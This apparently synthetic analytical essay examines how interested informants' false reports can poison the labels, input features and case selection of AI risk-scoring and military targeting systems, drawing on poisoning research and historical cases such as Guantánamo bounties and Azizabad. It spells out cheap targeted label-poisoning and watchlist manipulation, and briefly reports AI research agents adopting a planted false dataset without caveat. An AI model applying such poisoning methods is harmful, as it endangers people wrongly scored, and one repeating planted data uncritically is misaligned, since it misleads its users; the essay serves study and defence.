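# False reports from interested informants in AI targeting and risk scoring

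## Labels, risk scores and the people who report on others

Armies, police forces and child-protection agencies use AI systems to help decide whom to strike, whom to watch and which family to investigate. Some of the records these systems use began as one person's report about another, such as a paid agent naming a neighbour as a militant or a hotline caller accusing a former spouse. Many of these reports are true, but others are false and come from people who benefit if the agency believes them. False reports have always put the people they name at risk from the authorities. When a model is trained on them, they can also change the scores of people the informants never mentioned.

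An informant is a person or group outside the agency's own analysis staff that reports on others. Informants include paid agents, hotline callers, allied forces that pass on names, and military units that report the results of their own raids. An interested informant gains or loses depending on what the agency does with the report. Such an informant may still be honest. A woman who reports a violent former husband has a great deal at stake, and she may be the only person who knows the truth.

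### From labelled people to a risk score

Most systems that sort people into categories learn from examples. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, separates the training stage, when such a model learns from examples that come with the right answer, from the deployment stage, when it makes predictions about new cases. The answer attached to an example is called its label.

An invented town has 10,000 adults, 100 of whom belong to a smuggling ring, so the base rate, the true share of members in the population, is 1 per cent. The police have labels for 200 people: 40 "member" and 160 "not a member". The 40 are the seed list, the known cases used to train the model to recognise members. The police also know two facts, called features, about every adult: whether the person visits the harbour at night, and whether the person phones any number on a watchlist of numbers that the ring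 is thought to use. A very simple classifier groups the labelled people by these two features and calculates the share of each group labelled "member". That share becomes the risk score of everyone in town with the same features.

| Harbour at night | Phones a watchlisted number | Labelled people | Labelled "member" | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 24 | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
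| No | Yes | 30 | 6 | 0.20 |
| No | No | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |

The police flag everyone who scores above a threshold of 0.4, which here means everyone with both features. If 150 adults in the town have both and 60 of them are smugglers, the other 90 are false positives. The share of smugglers among those flagged is well below their score of 0.80 because the police calculated the score from a group in which one person in five was a smuggler, while in the town it is one in a hundred. Real systems use many more features and a fitted formula instead of a table, but they depend just as heavily on their labels.

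Now suppose a fish dealer wants to get rid of a competitor. He falsely tells the police that twelve of the competitor's drivers are smugglers, and the police record all twelve as members. The drivers load their vans at the harbour at night and don't phone anyone on the watchlist, so they fall in the second row of the table. That row now holds 52 labelled people, 22 of them recorded as members, and its score rises from 0.25 to 0.42. If 600 adults in the town share those features, the retrained model flags all 600, including crane operators, fishermen and, unless the dealer has changed how they work, his own drivers.

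### Mistakes, noise and poison

The twelve wrong labels would have moved the score just as far if a witness had honestly mistaken the drivers for other men. Honest error is one source of label noise, meaning wrong labels that arise without anyone intending to steer the model. Noise also arises because the person who assigns the label may lack information, experts make mistakes, and some categories are partly a matter of judgement, such as whether a man who cooks for an armed group belongs to it. Label poisoning means wrong labels that someone supplies on purpose to change what a model or its users decide. It is one form of what security researchers call data poisoning, in which, by NIST's definition, an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples.

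Motive matters because it affects who gets wrongly labelled. Suppose the police had wrongly labelled twelve adults picked at random. About 9,000 of the town's adults have neither feature, so roughly eleven of the twelve would be in the bottom row, raising its score from zero to about 0.10. The model would probably flag nobody new. The dealer's twelve labels are all in one small group, and they raise its score above the threshold.

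An agent who invents names to keep his pay is a borderline case. He lies deliberately, but if he does not care whom the police arrest, his false reports may be scattered much as honest mistakes are. If he picks names to fit what his handler already suspects, the reports concentrate on one group, and their effect on the model is closer to that of the dealer's reports.

### Four ways in

A report can enter as a training label, as the twelve accusations did. The closest public example from a deployed system is Google's Gmail filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how spammers tried to skew the filter by reporting huge volumes of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The episode is good evidence that people with a stake will feed false labels to a classifier. It is weak evidence about how well this works,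 because Bursztein gives no figure for how far the spammers moved the filter.

A report can also enter as an input feature, which requires no retraining. Suppose the dealer makes a single call and tells the police that the ring uses his competitor's phone number. The number goes on the watchlist. Every driver who calls his boss on that number now has both features, and his score jumps from 0.25 to 0.80, although the model and its training labels have not changed. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) demonstrated this route with AI systems that carry out research. The systems retrieved a planted false dataset in 84 per cent of runs, and in about half of all runs they drew the false conclusion without any caveat. The percentages do not carry over to risk scores, which are a different kind of product, but the experiment shows that false data can affect a system's output at the time of use.

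Some real systems use contact with known cases as a feature. In these systems, falsely adding one person to the seed list mislabels that person and raises the score of everyone who phones them.

The third way a report can influence the system is by opening a case. Even a perfectly accurate model would not help here, because the agency scores or searches only the people it was tipped off about. Suppose one house in ten in every part of the town contains untaxed cigarettes. If the dealer's calls send the police to twenty houses belonging to his competitor's staff, they can expect to find two offenders. They will find none in the dealer's own street because they did not search it. The records will then be accurate, but they will show smuggling only where the dealer sent the police.

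The after-action confirmation comes last. A squad raids a driver's home and then records whether he was a smuggler. The squad has an interest in the answer, because it may face questions if it raided an innocent family. Its answer may become a label the next time someone trains the model, so the model's mistake can become evidence that the model was right. NIST describes a technical parallel in attack detectors at industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a real attack later.

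A defence that works at one of these points may have no effect at another. Software that searches the training data for suspicious labels would not examine the call about the phone number, and retraining on clean labels would leave that number on the watchlist. An agency could verify every hotline call and still accept the raiding squad's account without checking it.

### An attacker with permission

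The usual catalogues of attackers fit the informant badly. A hacker has to get into a system, but an informant does not, because the agency asks for the data and often pays for it. Access controls, which NIST lists among the protections for training data, keep out only people who lack permission, which the informant has. *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) comes fairly close when it counts a "malicious insider" among those who might poison a dataset. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists states and their proxies, insiders, corporate competitors, criminals and activists. It also discusses hired annotators who deliberately mislabel chosen items, and human sources who plant corrupted data inside a foreign laboratory. All of these people set out to corrupt data or a model, whereas an informant like the fish dealer may not know that the police have a model.

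People who know little about a system can still fool it. NIST uses the term "black-box" for attacks by someone with little or no knowledge of the system, and considers them the most practical kind. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, whereas the research literature is full of powerful algorithmic ones. In a case study cited by NIST, Apruzzese and others examined a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images, which is more complicated than making a false accusation.

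Convincing false reports are also becoming easier to write. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) points out that an agent can give a language model real names, an organisation chart and his own past reports, and get back plausible stories to sell to his handler. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, thinks agents may already be doing this, though he cites no case.

An informant wants a particular decision about one person or group. Researchers distinguish attacks that degrade a model overall from targeted attacks, which change its output for a few chosen cases. Operators can usually detect broad damage by measuring the model's accuracy, but targeted damage is much harder to see. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the labels can easily cause targeted damage by inserting several mislabeled examples, so most research on targeted poisoning studies the harder problem of an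 attacker who can alter the examples but not their labels. An informant can use the easier method, since the dealer can supply the label "smuggler" even though he cannot change the drivers' phone records.

The informant may not need much data either. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that in most poisoning papers the attacker can alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, access that was rare in practice. But the twelve false labels in the town make up under 6 per cent of the training data and still account for 23 per cent of the row that matters. NIST describes attacks on a subpopulation, a group that shares certain features. These attacks need little knowledge of the model, and the number of false examples they need is proportional to the size of the group, so an attack on a small clan or a single street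 could need very few.

### Accusing and shielding

Informants lie to get things flagged and to keep them from being flagged. Besides the spammers who vouched for their own messages, Bursztein describes people who abuse reporting tools to get legitimate content punished, sometimes to take down a competitor and sometimes for revenge. *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) gives an example of both kinds of lie, in which a company trains a spam filter on labels from its managers. The head of research thinks most messages from the sales department are useless, so he marks all of them as spam. The head of sales expects this and marks all of them as work. Neither needs to understand the algorithm. Their strategies may be poor ones, as Meir and colleagues note, but they still contaminate the data. In the formal version of the problem, each labeller wants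 a classifier that agrees with his own labels on as many items as possible. An informant with a grudge cares about far fewer items, perhaps only one, so he has less reason to care how his lie affects everyone else's score.

Shielding can take little effort if the informant falsifies the right input. Suppose the fish dealer belongs to the ring himself and his men have both features. To bring their score of 0.80 below the threshold with false labels, he would have to get 31 people with both features recorded as "not a member". If he can instead persuade the police to take one phone number off the watchlist, men who call no other number on it drop to 0.25 at once. Shielding is also less likely to be noticed than a false accusation, because a family that suffers a wrongful raid may complain and prompt an inquiry, while passing over a smuggler leaves no case to review.

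The dealer's men could instead stop going to the harbour at night. *Strategic Classification* (2015) studies that kind of evasion as a game in which a "Jury" designs a classifier and a "Contestant" then changes his own attributes to get a better result, at some cost to himself. The Jury can make use of that cost, and for certain kinds of cost the paper finds a classifier whose error comes close to the theoretical minimum. But when an informant accuses a rival, the informant changes the record and the rival lives with the result, and the informant may have to do no more than make a phone call.

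### How much anyone can show

Public evidence of informants corrupting a deployed AI model is scarce. Hershkovitz presents four prominent cases of data poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users manipulated through conversation in 2016; the manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large collection of images and captions from the web; the Russian-linked Pravda network of propaganda sites; and a 2018 research study on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None involves one person informing on another. The Gmail attacks are a closer match, but at worst they caused email to be sorted incorrectly.

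The gap has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps few informants have ever changed a model's scores. Armies and police forces also seldom let outsiders see their training data, and a false label in a database looks just like a true one. Research priorities play a part too. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most work on attacks concerns evasion, in which inputs are altered to fool a finished model, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and the theft of models.

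The argument that interested informants endanger these systems therefore has to draw on several kinds of evidence. In documented cases from wars and civil agencies, officials acted on lies from informants with a stake in the outcome, mostly with no AI involved. Official documents and testimony show what kinds of records go into databases and into targeting systems such as Lavender, which the Israeli military used to score residents of Gaza. Laboratory experiments measure how much a given share of false labels changes a model. Claims about a particular deployed system have to be inferred from this evidence, and the inference is weakest where the agency has disclosed least about its data.

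## What informants gain from a false report

Some informants lie for money. Enrique Alonso and two other paid informants of the Dallas police planted fake drugs on innocent people, whom officers then arrested. The Washington Times (2005) reported that more than two dozen people, most of them Mexican-Americans, spent months in jail before it emerged that the supposed cocaine was gypsum or billiard chalk. In 2001 alone, Mark Delapaz, the detective who ran Alonso, purportedly paid him more than $200,000 in department cash. The arrests also won Delapaz and his team public praise, so the detective best placed to check Alonso's reports benefited from them too. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Dallas Police Department Drug Informants Sentenced on Civil Rights Violations* (2004), the three informants received prison terms of 33 to 41 months. The American bounties behind some Guantánamo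 detentions and Colombia's rewards for combat kills created the same financial motive.

Informants who want revenge may denounce someone without being paid. In *A Theory of Irregular War I* and the chapters that follow it, the political scientist Kalyvas (2006) describes a Greek village mayor whom rebels killed during the wartime occupation. The mayor had falsely promised to marry a woman, and her brother had probably denounced him. The mayor's post also brought him into frequent contact with the occupation authorities, which may have been the deciding factor against him. Kalyvas thinks the most likely victims of denunciation are people who have personal enemies and also seem like the type to be disloyal.

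Political rivals have a similar reason to lie, although the best-known recent example is disputed. On 28 September 2016 an American air strike near Galkayo in Somalia killed ten fighters. The EastAfrican's *Somalia* (2016) reported that the US military first said it had hit the jihadist group al-Shabaab in self-defence. The dead were local militiamen from the region of Galmudug, according to Arab News' *US airstrike in Somalia killed local militia, not Al-Shabab*, and officials there accused the rival region of Puntland of duping the Americans. Although Puntland had a motive, nobody has shown that it lied, and a Washington Post investigation cited by the monitoring group Airwars traced the first suspicion to American surveillance imagery.

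Prisoners can trade information for leniency. Kalyvas quotes a British officer who fought insurgents in Malaya and recalled that captured fighters "bought their lives" with information. The officer did not say that any of it was false, but a prisoner who can save his life by informing has a reason to name someone even if he knows nothing.

People who are still free may feel the same pressure. *'It's Not Gossip, It's True'* (Janssens, 2020) is the first archival study of denunciation in Guatemala's civil war. It uses confidential police files from 1970 to 1985, which hold signed and anonymous letters, telegrams and notes of phone calls. Janssens found a wide range of personal and opportunistic motives but argues that denouncing others was also a way to survive a war that left people few choices. Earlier scholars had mostly regarded denunciation as spontaneous and voluntary. Janssens's doctoral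 dissertation, *Bound by Blood*, also draws on thousands of interviews that the Catholic Church conducted after the war. Many Guatemalans accused others pre-emptively, hoping to clear themselves and their communities of the army's suspicion. Others acted out of envy of a neighbour's wealth or popularity, and some grew rich by denouncing people. Because accusers with a grudge had good reason to sound patriotic, historians have to infer the motive behind a letter, and it is often even harder to establish whether the accusation was true.

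### Why armies listen to neighbours

An army fighting insurgents who dress as civilians often cannot find them, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem. He cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to any contact with insurgents. An army can punish whole villages instead, but this tends to backfire, because people who obey are then hardly safer than people who resist, and some join the insurgents. The army therefore needs to know which individuals are helping the insurgents.

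Insurgents' neighbours often know who they are. Armies' other sources of information are poor. Photographs and captured documents are hard to interpret, torture produces false confessions, and regular paid informers are hard to recruit in contested countryside and easy to spot. Armies therefore depend heavily on denunciation, in which ordinary people volunteer information about particular individuals.

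Informants can use a false report to turn an army against a neighbour. Most people are unwilling to kill a rival themselves, but many will name the rival to someone who might. American soldiers in Iraq received so many accusations rooted in family feuds and stolen cows that one officer compared them to *The Jerry Springer Show*, a television programme known for domestic quarrels. Kalyvas describes this kind of violence as a joint product, since the army supplies the force and the denouncer chooses the target.

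Fear of retaliation keeps many people from denouncing others. The victim's family may denounce the denouncer to the other side, and anonymity is hard to keep in a village. In one Greek village so many people recognised a hooded informer that he had to take the hood off.

In Kalyvas's model, a villager denounces a rival when *x* is greater than *q* × *y*, where *x* is the satisfaction of having the rival killed, *y* is the harm of being killed in return, and *q* is the chance that the rival's family retaliates successfully. In Kalyvas's example, *x* = 33 and *y* = 100, so the villager denounces only if *q* is below 0.33. That chance depends on who controls the village. A clearly stronger side can protect its informants, but when the two sides are equally strong, neither can, so villagers keep quiet. The model therefore predicts little targeted killing in the most contested villages.

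It also predicts little targeted killing where one side has complete control. Denouncing someone is safest there, but the enemy has almost no helpers left, so most accusations are probably false and the army has reason to ignore them. In risk-scoring terms, the base rate of enemy helpers is close to zero. Targeted killing should be most common where one side is dominant but still has hidden opponents.

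Kalyvas acknowledges that his model simplifies by assuming that villagers judge these risks well and expect the balance of power to last. The model also leaves out why people denounce others. It explains restraint only where the victim's family can guess who talked and has a rival force to tell, so a hotline caller in a peaceful city has much less reason to fear retaliation.

### When lying pays

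A general version of the informant's calculation needs four quantities. Lying pays, compared with staying silent, when

*chance of acceptance × reward > chance of exposure × loss.*

Suppose an agency offers $5,000 for the name of a smuggler. If an informant makes one up, there is a 0.5 chance that the agency accepts it and a 0.1 chance that someone exposes the lie, which would cost him $10,000 in fines and lost work. His expected gain is $2,500 and his expected loss is $1,000, so the lie is worth $1,500 to him on average. To deter him by exposure alone, the agency would have to raise the chance of catching him above 0.25. Otherwise, it would have to raise the loss above $25,000, which may be more than he owns. It could also cut the reward below $2,000, but that might drive away honest informants too. Paying only for reports that prove true also reduces the expected reward for lying.

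An informant can gain from a false report without being paid. The Greek brother wanted the mayor dead, so cutting the cash reward would not have deterred him. For someone the army already suspects, staying silent is itself dangerous. If silence carries an expected loss equivalent to $4,000, and naming anyone removes that danger, the false report is worth $5,500 more than silence. The chance of exposure would then have to exceed 0.65 to deter it.

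Greater scepticism does not always deter false reports. In Kalyvas's model, the informant's expected gain and risk both rise and fall in proportion to the chance that the army acts, because the family retaliates only if the army has killed someone. If the army believed fewer accusations, an informant who stood to benefit from lying would still benefit, though by less.

It is rarely known how likely a false report is to be accepted or exposed, but war seems to make acceptance more likely and exposure less likely. In *Fog of War*, Kalyvas and Kocher analysed records of the Phoenix Program, through which the United States and its allies targeted suspected Vietcong members. Three independent pieces of intelligence were enough to classify a suspect as confirmed. Only about 10 per cent of the people targeted, and fewer than 3 per cent of those killed, met that standard. Some of the unconfirmed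 were no doubt Vietcong, but the programme clearly acted against many people without meeting its own modest standard of proof. Kalyvas also found very few cases of effective cross-checking in civil wars, especially where no side had full control.

Armies may also have less reason to catch lying informants than one would expect, because killings based on false reports can still produce obedience. Kalyvas argues that targeted killing can frighten people into obeying even when many of the victims are innocent. People help the enemy in secret, so neighbours often cannot tell whether a victim did, and many assume that he must have.

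In Dallas the chance of exposure was low for more ordinary reasons. The police used to delay laboratory tests until shortly before trial, according to The Seattle Times' *Dallas sniffs police scandal; cocaine tests fake, officers suspended* (2002). This saved money because defendants often accepted plea deals first. When a large seizure turned out to be fake, the police gave Alonso a lie-detector test. The Dallas Morning News' *Informant Cites Polygraph Error in Police Investigation* reported his later testimony that he could carry on because the examiner had asked the wrong question, which was whether he knew the substance was Sheetrock, a brand of wallboard.

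### What a biased informant can convey

An agency that knows an informant exaggerates might hope to correct for it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much a biased adviser can convey to a listener who knows about the bias. In their model, the adviser can say anything without direct penalty, and the listener cannot verify it. Economists call this cheap talk.

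Suppose a man's dangerousness lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the informant knows the value. The handler wants to set the level of surveillance equal to it, while the informant always wants the level 0.1 higher than the value. If the handler believed exact figures, the informant would report a 0.4 as a 0.5. The handler would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the informant would add more, and soon the handler could learn nothing from exact figures.

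A vaguer report can still be believable. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives a formula for how many different messages the informant can credibly send. With a bias of 0.1 he can use at most two, "low" for values below 0.3 and "high" for values above it. The handler responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. For a man at 0.3, the informant would like surveillance of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. He prefers the response to "low" for anyone less dangerous and the response to "high" for anyone more dangerous, so he has no reason to lie. He could use three categories with a bias of 0.05, but with a bias of 0.25 or more his reports carry no information.

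An informant who wants his rival arrested, guilty or not, is worse still. Wolitzky notes that a listener learns nothing from a sender if he knows the sender always wants the same one of two actions. An informant who is paid for any arrest, and does not care whose, may be more useful. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller who only wants to make a sale can still tell a buyer truthfully which of two goods is better. The paid informant could likewise say truthfully which of two men is likelier to be a smuggler. But Wolitzky doubts that such honesty is robust, since even a slight preference for one answer might decide what the sender says. The informant's answer may depend, for example, on whether one of the men owes him money.

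Real agencies can sometimes check a report or punish a liar, which the handler in the model cannot do. But that handler knows exactly how biased the informant is. A real handler may not know that the informant has a grudge, and will then give the report far more weight than it deserves.

### Telling the truth until a lie is worth more

A handler who cannot see an informant's motives can judge him by his record instead. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how one person decides whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. A source becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and this can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But an enemy can do the same for a while, and at some point he may gain more by using his reputation to deceive.

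Suppose a source earns $500 a month for true reports and expects to continue for two years, so he has $12,000 to lose if he is caught lying. Having a business rival arrested would be worth $20,000 to him, and a 0.5 chance of exposure makes his expected loss $6,000. While he is new, the handler has a 0.2 chance of believing him, so his expected gain is only $4,000 and he tells the truth. Once a run of accurate reports has raised that chance to 0.9, the same lie has an expected gain of $18,000. The temptation also grows as the relationship nears its end. If the handler is leaving in three months, the source has only $1,500 of future pay to lose. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study reputation in the handling of intelligence sources, note that in such models trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

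Requiring a good record mainly weeds out careless sources. Suppose a handler has 100 new sources. Sixty are honest and always right, 20 are careless and right half the time, and 20 are patient liars who report accurately until they have a valuable lie to tell. After five reports each, if none of the liars has lied yet, all the honest sources and patient liars have perfect records, but on average fewer than one of the careless sources does. Among sources with perfect records, the honest share is 74 per cent, up from 60, so the record is useful to the handler. But the share of patient liars has also risen, from 20 to 25 per cent.

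A good record therefore does not make a source's next report safe to trust, especially if the source has far more at stake in it than in the earlier ones. A risk model that weighted reports by their source's past accuracy would give a great deal of weight to a false report from someone who had told the truth until then to earn trust.

The Seattle Times reported that the Dallas informant had worked with narcotics officers in more than 70 investigations. He does not fit Sobel's theory neatly, because he lied repeatedly. Some of his apparent successes may also have been lies that ended in plea deals before any laboratory test, so his record may partly reflect how often the police believed him rather than how often he told the truth.

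### Informants who are right for bad reasons

A malicious report can still be true. During the Second World War, British agents passed through the Norwegian village of Telavaag, bringing coffee and other goods. Kalyvas recounts that a woman who had not received her share informed the Germans. Her information was correct, and the Germans burned the village and deported all its men. Similarly, a jealous wife may have known for years that her husband was a spy but report him only when she discovers his affair.

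Agencies would lose a lot of intelligence if they turned interested informants away. Kalyvas cites a claim that informers within the IRA supplied more than two-thirds of the authorities' intelligence on it. According to Janssens's earlier conference paper, *It's not gossip, it's true!*, most of the informants who fed military intelligence in Guatemala were civilians. People with a grievance against an armed group are often those who have dealt with it most closely. For example, Greeks whom the partisans had mistreated gave the Germans a lot of information about the resistance.

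The secrecy that honest informants need for protection also makes liars harder to catch. American commanders in Tal Afar, Iraq, once planned to circulate a list of 1,400 people with suspected insurgent connections for local sheikhs to confirm or reject. They dropped the plan because few sheikhs would vouch for or accuse anyone in front of other Iraqis.

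## Detentions and strikes that rested on interested sources

In the four cases that follow, armies detained or killed people whom someone with a stake in the matter had described as enemies. None of the cases was a failure of AI, but each left official records that list particular people as militants, and a military risk model would learn from such records.

### Prisoners and bounties at Guantánamo

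After going to war in Afghanistan in 2001, the United States offered rewards for members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban. *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues) reproduces some of the leaflets. One promised "millions of dollars", enough to look after a whole tribe for life, and another offered about $4,285 to any citizen who helped with a capture. Reward-seekers handed captives to American soldiers or to the Northern Alliance, the Afghan forces fighting the Taliban, and often disappeared soon afterwards. The soldiers had little chance to check the reward-seekers' stories.

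Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University studied 517 summaries of evidence that the US government had written for hearings in 2004 and 2005, at which military panels decided whether each prisoner at Guantánamo Bay was an "enemy combatant". By the team's count, American forces had captured 5 per cent of the 517 prisoners. Officials had given a captor or a place of capture for 56 per cent of the prisoners, and Pakistan or the Northern Alliance had captured 86 per cent of that group, or 47 per cent of all 517. The team, whose two lead authors represented Guantánamo detainees, assumes that third parties made most of the unexplained captures too, since the government would presumably have known about its own. That is plausible, but the summaries don't show how many captors received money, and Pakistani police could also arrest a foreigner without being paid.

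The Pentagon asked researchers at the West Point military academy to review the same summaries and respond to the criticism. Felter and Brachman (2007), in *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries*, removed a duplicate and classed 73 per cent of the rest as a "demonstrated threat". A prisoner fell into this class if officials had alleged at least one of four things:

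- he had taken part in or supported hostilities (56 per cent of summaries);
- he had served as a fighter (35 per cent);
- he had attended a training camp (35 per cent);
- he had possessed or trained with weapons beyond rifles and other small arms (29 per cent).

All but six summaries contained at least one of the twelve warning signs, mild or serious, that the researchers looked for. According to JURIST's *CSRT summaries show most Guantanamo detainees pose terror threat*, the West Point team also accused the Seton Hall team of leaving out relevant data, reading phrases out of context and speculating.

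The 73 per cent figure does not resolve the worry about bounties, because Felter and Brachman counted a threat as demonstrated when officials had alleged it. If a bounty hunter said that his captive was a fighter and an official wrote this down, the captive counted as a demonstrated threat. Felter and Brachman wrote that they could not comment on whether the summaries were true or complete, and they found no information about the captor for 286 of the 516 prisoners. Other allegations had better support, such as the 56 cases in which the prisoner had reportedly admitted fighting American or allied forces.

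The two teams also read the same documents differently. A later Seton Hall analysis (2007) found only 21 summaries in which officials alleged that the prisoner had ever been on a battlefield, while the West Point researchers counted 104 men who had served on the front lines. The two categories may not match exactly, but anyone turning these summaries into training labels would have to choose between readings that differ by a factor of about five.

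Some of the captives were certainly not what their captors claimed. At least two dozen were Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority who had fled persecution in China. Bounty hunters seized them in Pakistan, and the US government first classed them as enemy combatants but later decided that many were not. The evidence against them included rifles, stays in guest houses and unnamed associates, and Denbeaux and colleagues point out that officials held much the same evidence against many other prisoners. Their cases show that the process could fail, but not how often it did.

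A prisoner who was sold for a reward may still have been a fighter. Suppose 1,000 strangers pass through a border district and 100 of them are fighters. Without a reward, villagers hand over only people they think they have seen fighting, say 30 fighters and 10 others. With a large reward, they hand over 60 fighters and 240 others. The army then holds twice as many fighters as it would without the reward, but they make up 20 per cent of its prisoners instead of 75. A man the villagers sold is therefore probably not a fighter, though he is twice as likely to be one as a stranger picked at random. A panel judging his case needs evidence that did not come from the people who sold him.

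### A raid on a rival's house in Azizabad

On the night of 21 August 2008, American and Afghan troops raided the village of Azizabad in western Afghanistan, hoping to capture or kill a Taliban commander called Mullah Sadeq. The US military later said about 55 people had died, 33 of them civilians and 22 militants. United Nations and Afghan government investigators put the number of civilian deaths at around 90, including many children, according to the news report *Afghan sentenced to death over killer US air strikes*.

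The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010) gives the background. ArmorGroup, a private company guarding the nearby Shindand airbase, hired its guards through two local strongmen whom its staff called Mr White and Mr Pink. They became rivals, and Pink shot White dead in December 2007. White's brother, known as White II, took over his business, and ArmorGroup dismissed Pink's men for passing Pink information about the base. By the summer of 2008, a sister company that cleared mines for the United Nations was also paying White II about $12,350 a month. Pink could hope for revenge and business if the Americans killed White II.

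The tip came from two Afghans whom an American army sergeant called Romeo and Juliet. They told him that Sadeq and other Taliban commanders would meet at White II's house that night. The sergeant passed this to the Marines, who confirmed that Sadeq was on the military's target list. Another officer told the Marines that White II was Sadeq's uncle and that Sadeq wanted his help with a deal, perhaps to make peace with the government. Romeo and Juliet had earlier told a similar story, in which White II planned to buy Sadeq a government post.

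These checks made the visit more believable, but they did not establish that it was happening. According to the committee's partly redacted published account, the sergeant again learned through Romeo and Juliet that Sadeq had arrived. The troops came under fire as they approached the village, and in the long battle that followed, the Americans used a gunship and dropped a bomb from a drone. White II and seven guards who worked for ArmorGroup or its sister company died.

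Within days people were blaming Pink. A manager at the mine-clearing company wrote in an email that the local source was believed to be a member of Pink's militia who had pointed out White II's compound. A spokesman for President Hamid Karzai blamed "total misinformation" and personal animosity. Inter Press Service reported that Afghan officials were certain a rival of a dead clan leader had misled the American commanders. In February 2009 an Afghan court convicted Pink, evidently the man the press named as Mohammad Nader, of supplying the false information and sentenced him to death. But the verdict was later overruled, and the American general who investigated the raid had already dismissed the story of a feud as "without merit". In the committee's account, only the manager's email connects the tipsters to Pink, and the manager was repeating what others believed.

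The soldiers found rifles, body armour, ammunition, cash and anti-tank mines at the house, but these do not settle the question. A man who supplied armed guards would own most of these things anyway, though the mines are harder to explain. His guards might well have fired on armed strangers approaching at night, whoever was visiting. An army sergeant had also heard that White II gave some of his contract money to Taliban commanders, but he said nobody could act on this because it came from a single source. Both sides may be partly right, because Pink's men could have sent the tip and still been telling the truth about the meeting.

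The Americans had enough information to be suspicious, but it was scattered. Some of them knew Pink well enough to have proposed him as a target that spring. Yet the army's senior intelligence officer in the area told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had not known White II supplied guards to the airbase. An analyst who did not know about that contract could hardly ask who would profit from White II's death.

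The dead were also hard to classify. The American investigators counted 22 of them as "anti-Coalition militia", but said some of these may have been security contractors for ArmorGroup. A database that recorded only the count could list men who guarded an American base as enemy fighters.

### Allies with an enemy of their own near Galkayo

The United States eventually accepted that the men it had killed near Galkayo in September 2016 were Galmudug militiamen. Whether Puntland's forces tricked the Americans into the strike is still disputed. Puntland denied this and told The EastAfrican that the operation had targeted militants planning attacks on its territory.

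Puntland had reasons to want Galmudug's soldiers dead. A local analysis, *US Strike on Galmudug Soldiers fuels clan tensions between Puntland and Galmudug* (2016), reports that about thirty people died in November 2015 when the two fought over the boundary through Galkayo. In August 2016 two vehicle bombs hit the Puntland side of the city, and many residents accused Galmudug's authorities of helping al-Shabaab. The Americans shared a base with Puntland's intelligence service and needed its help against Islamic State, so they had reason to stay on good terms with it.

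The accounts differ on who first identified the group as al-Shabaab. According to Puntland's sources, seven armed pickup trucks had parked outside a hamlet east of the city. Puntland's forces scouted them with the help of American drones and reportedly recognised their leader as a known al-Shabaab explosives expert. In the Washington Post's account, which Airwars reproduces, an American official said the American surveillance imagery came first. Puntland's forces then went to investigate, came under fire in poor light and asked for air support. In its revised statement that November, the US military attributed the strike to both Puntland's request and the Americans' own assessment.

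The official's account weakens the claim that Puntland invented the threat, but it does not rule out a later lie. If the Americans told their partners that the trucks looked suspicious, a Puntland officer could have lied simply by agreeing and supplying a name. His answer would have seemed to confirm the imagery, even if he knew that the men came from Galmudug. He could equally have made an honest mistake. Nobody has published the evidence that would settle which happened.

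The gunfire was also weak evidence that the men were al-Shabaab. Soldiers from Galmudug had their own reasons to shoot at a patrol from Puntland, so gunfire was to be expected either way. It was similarly ambiguous for the troops at Azizabad.

The US military's first check of the result was also wrong. The day after the strike, its Africa Command announced that it had assessed all credible evidence and that reports of non-combatant casualties were incorrect. It changed its account of who had died only after a review that began on 4 October. By then, Galmudug's officials had released pictures of destroyed government vehicles, crowds had burned American flags, and Somalia's cabinet had demanded an explanation. Without that pressure, the record might still list nine dead al-Shabaab fighters. The death toll remains uncertain because the US military later counted 10 dead, Galmudug 13 and some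 Somali officials 22.

### Colombian soldiers who reported their own kills

In Colombia the informants were soldiers reporting their own results. Between 2002 and 2008, army units abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on their bodies and reported them as guerrillas who had died in combat. Colombians call these killings "false positives", although the soldiers typically chose victims they knew were not guerrillas, such as petty criminals, homeless people and the mentally ill.

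*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2016) traces the killings to a system of rewards. President Álvaro Uribe took office in 2002 and promised to defeat the guerrillas. Under a secret directive of November 2005, the government paid for each guerrilla killed or captured. The directive did not explicitly bar soldiers from claiming the money, and it limited the number of rewards for guerrilla leaders but not for ordinary fighters. Units did not need approval before an operation, and they could use intelligence gathered afterwards to justify a killing. Soldiers also earned leave, which one soldier put at 15 days for a killing, and officers improved their chances of promotion.

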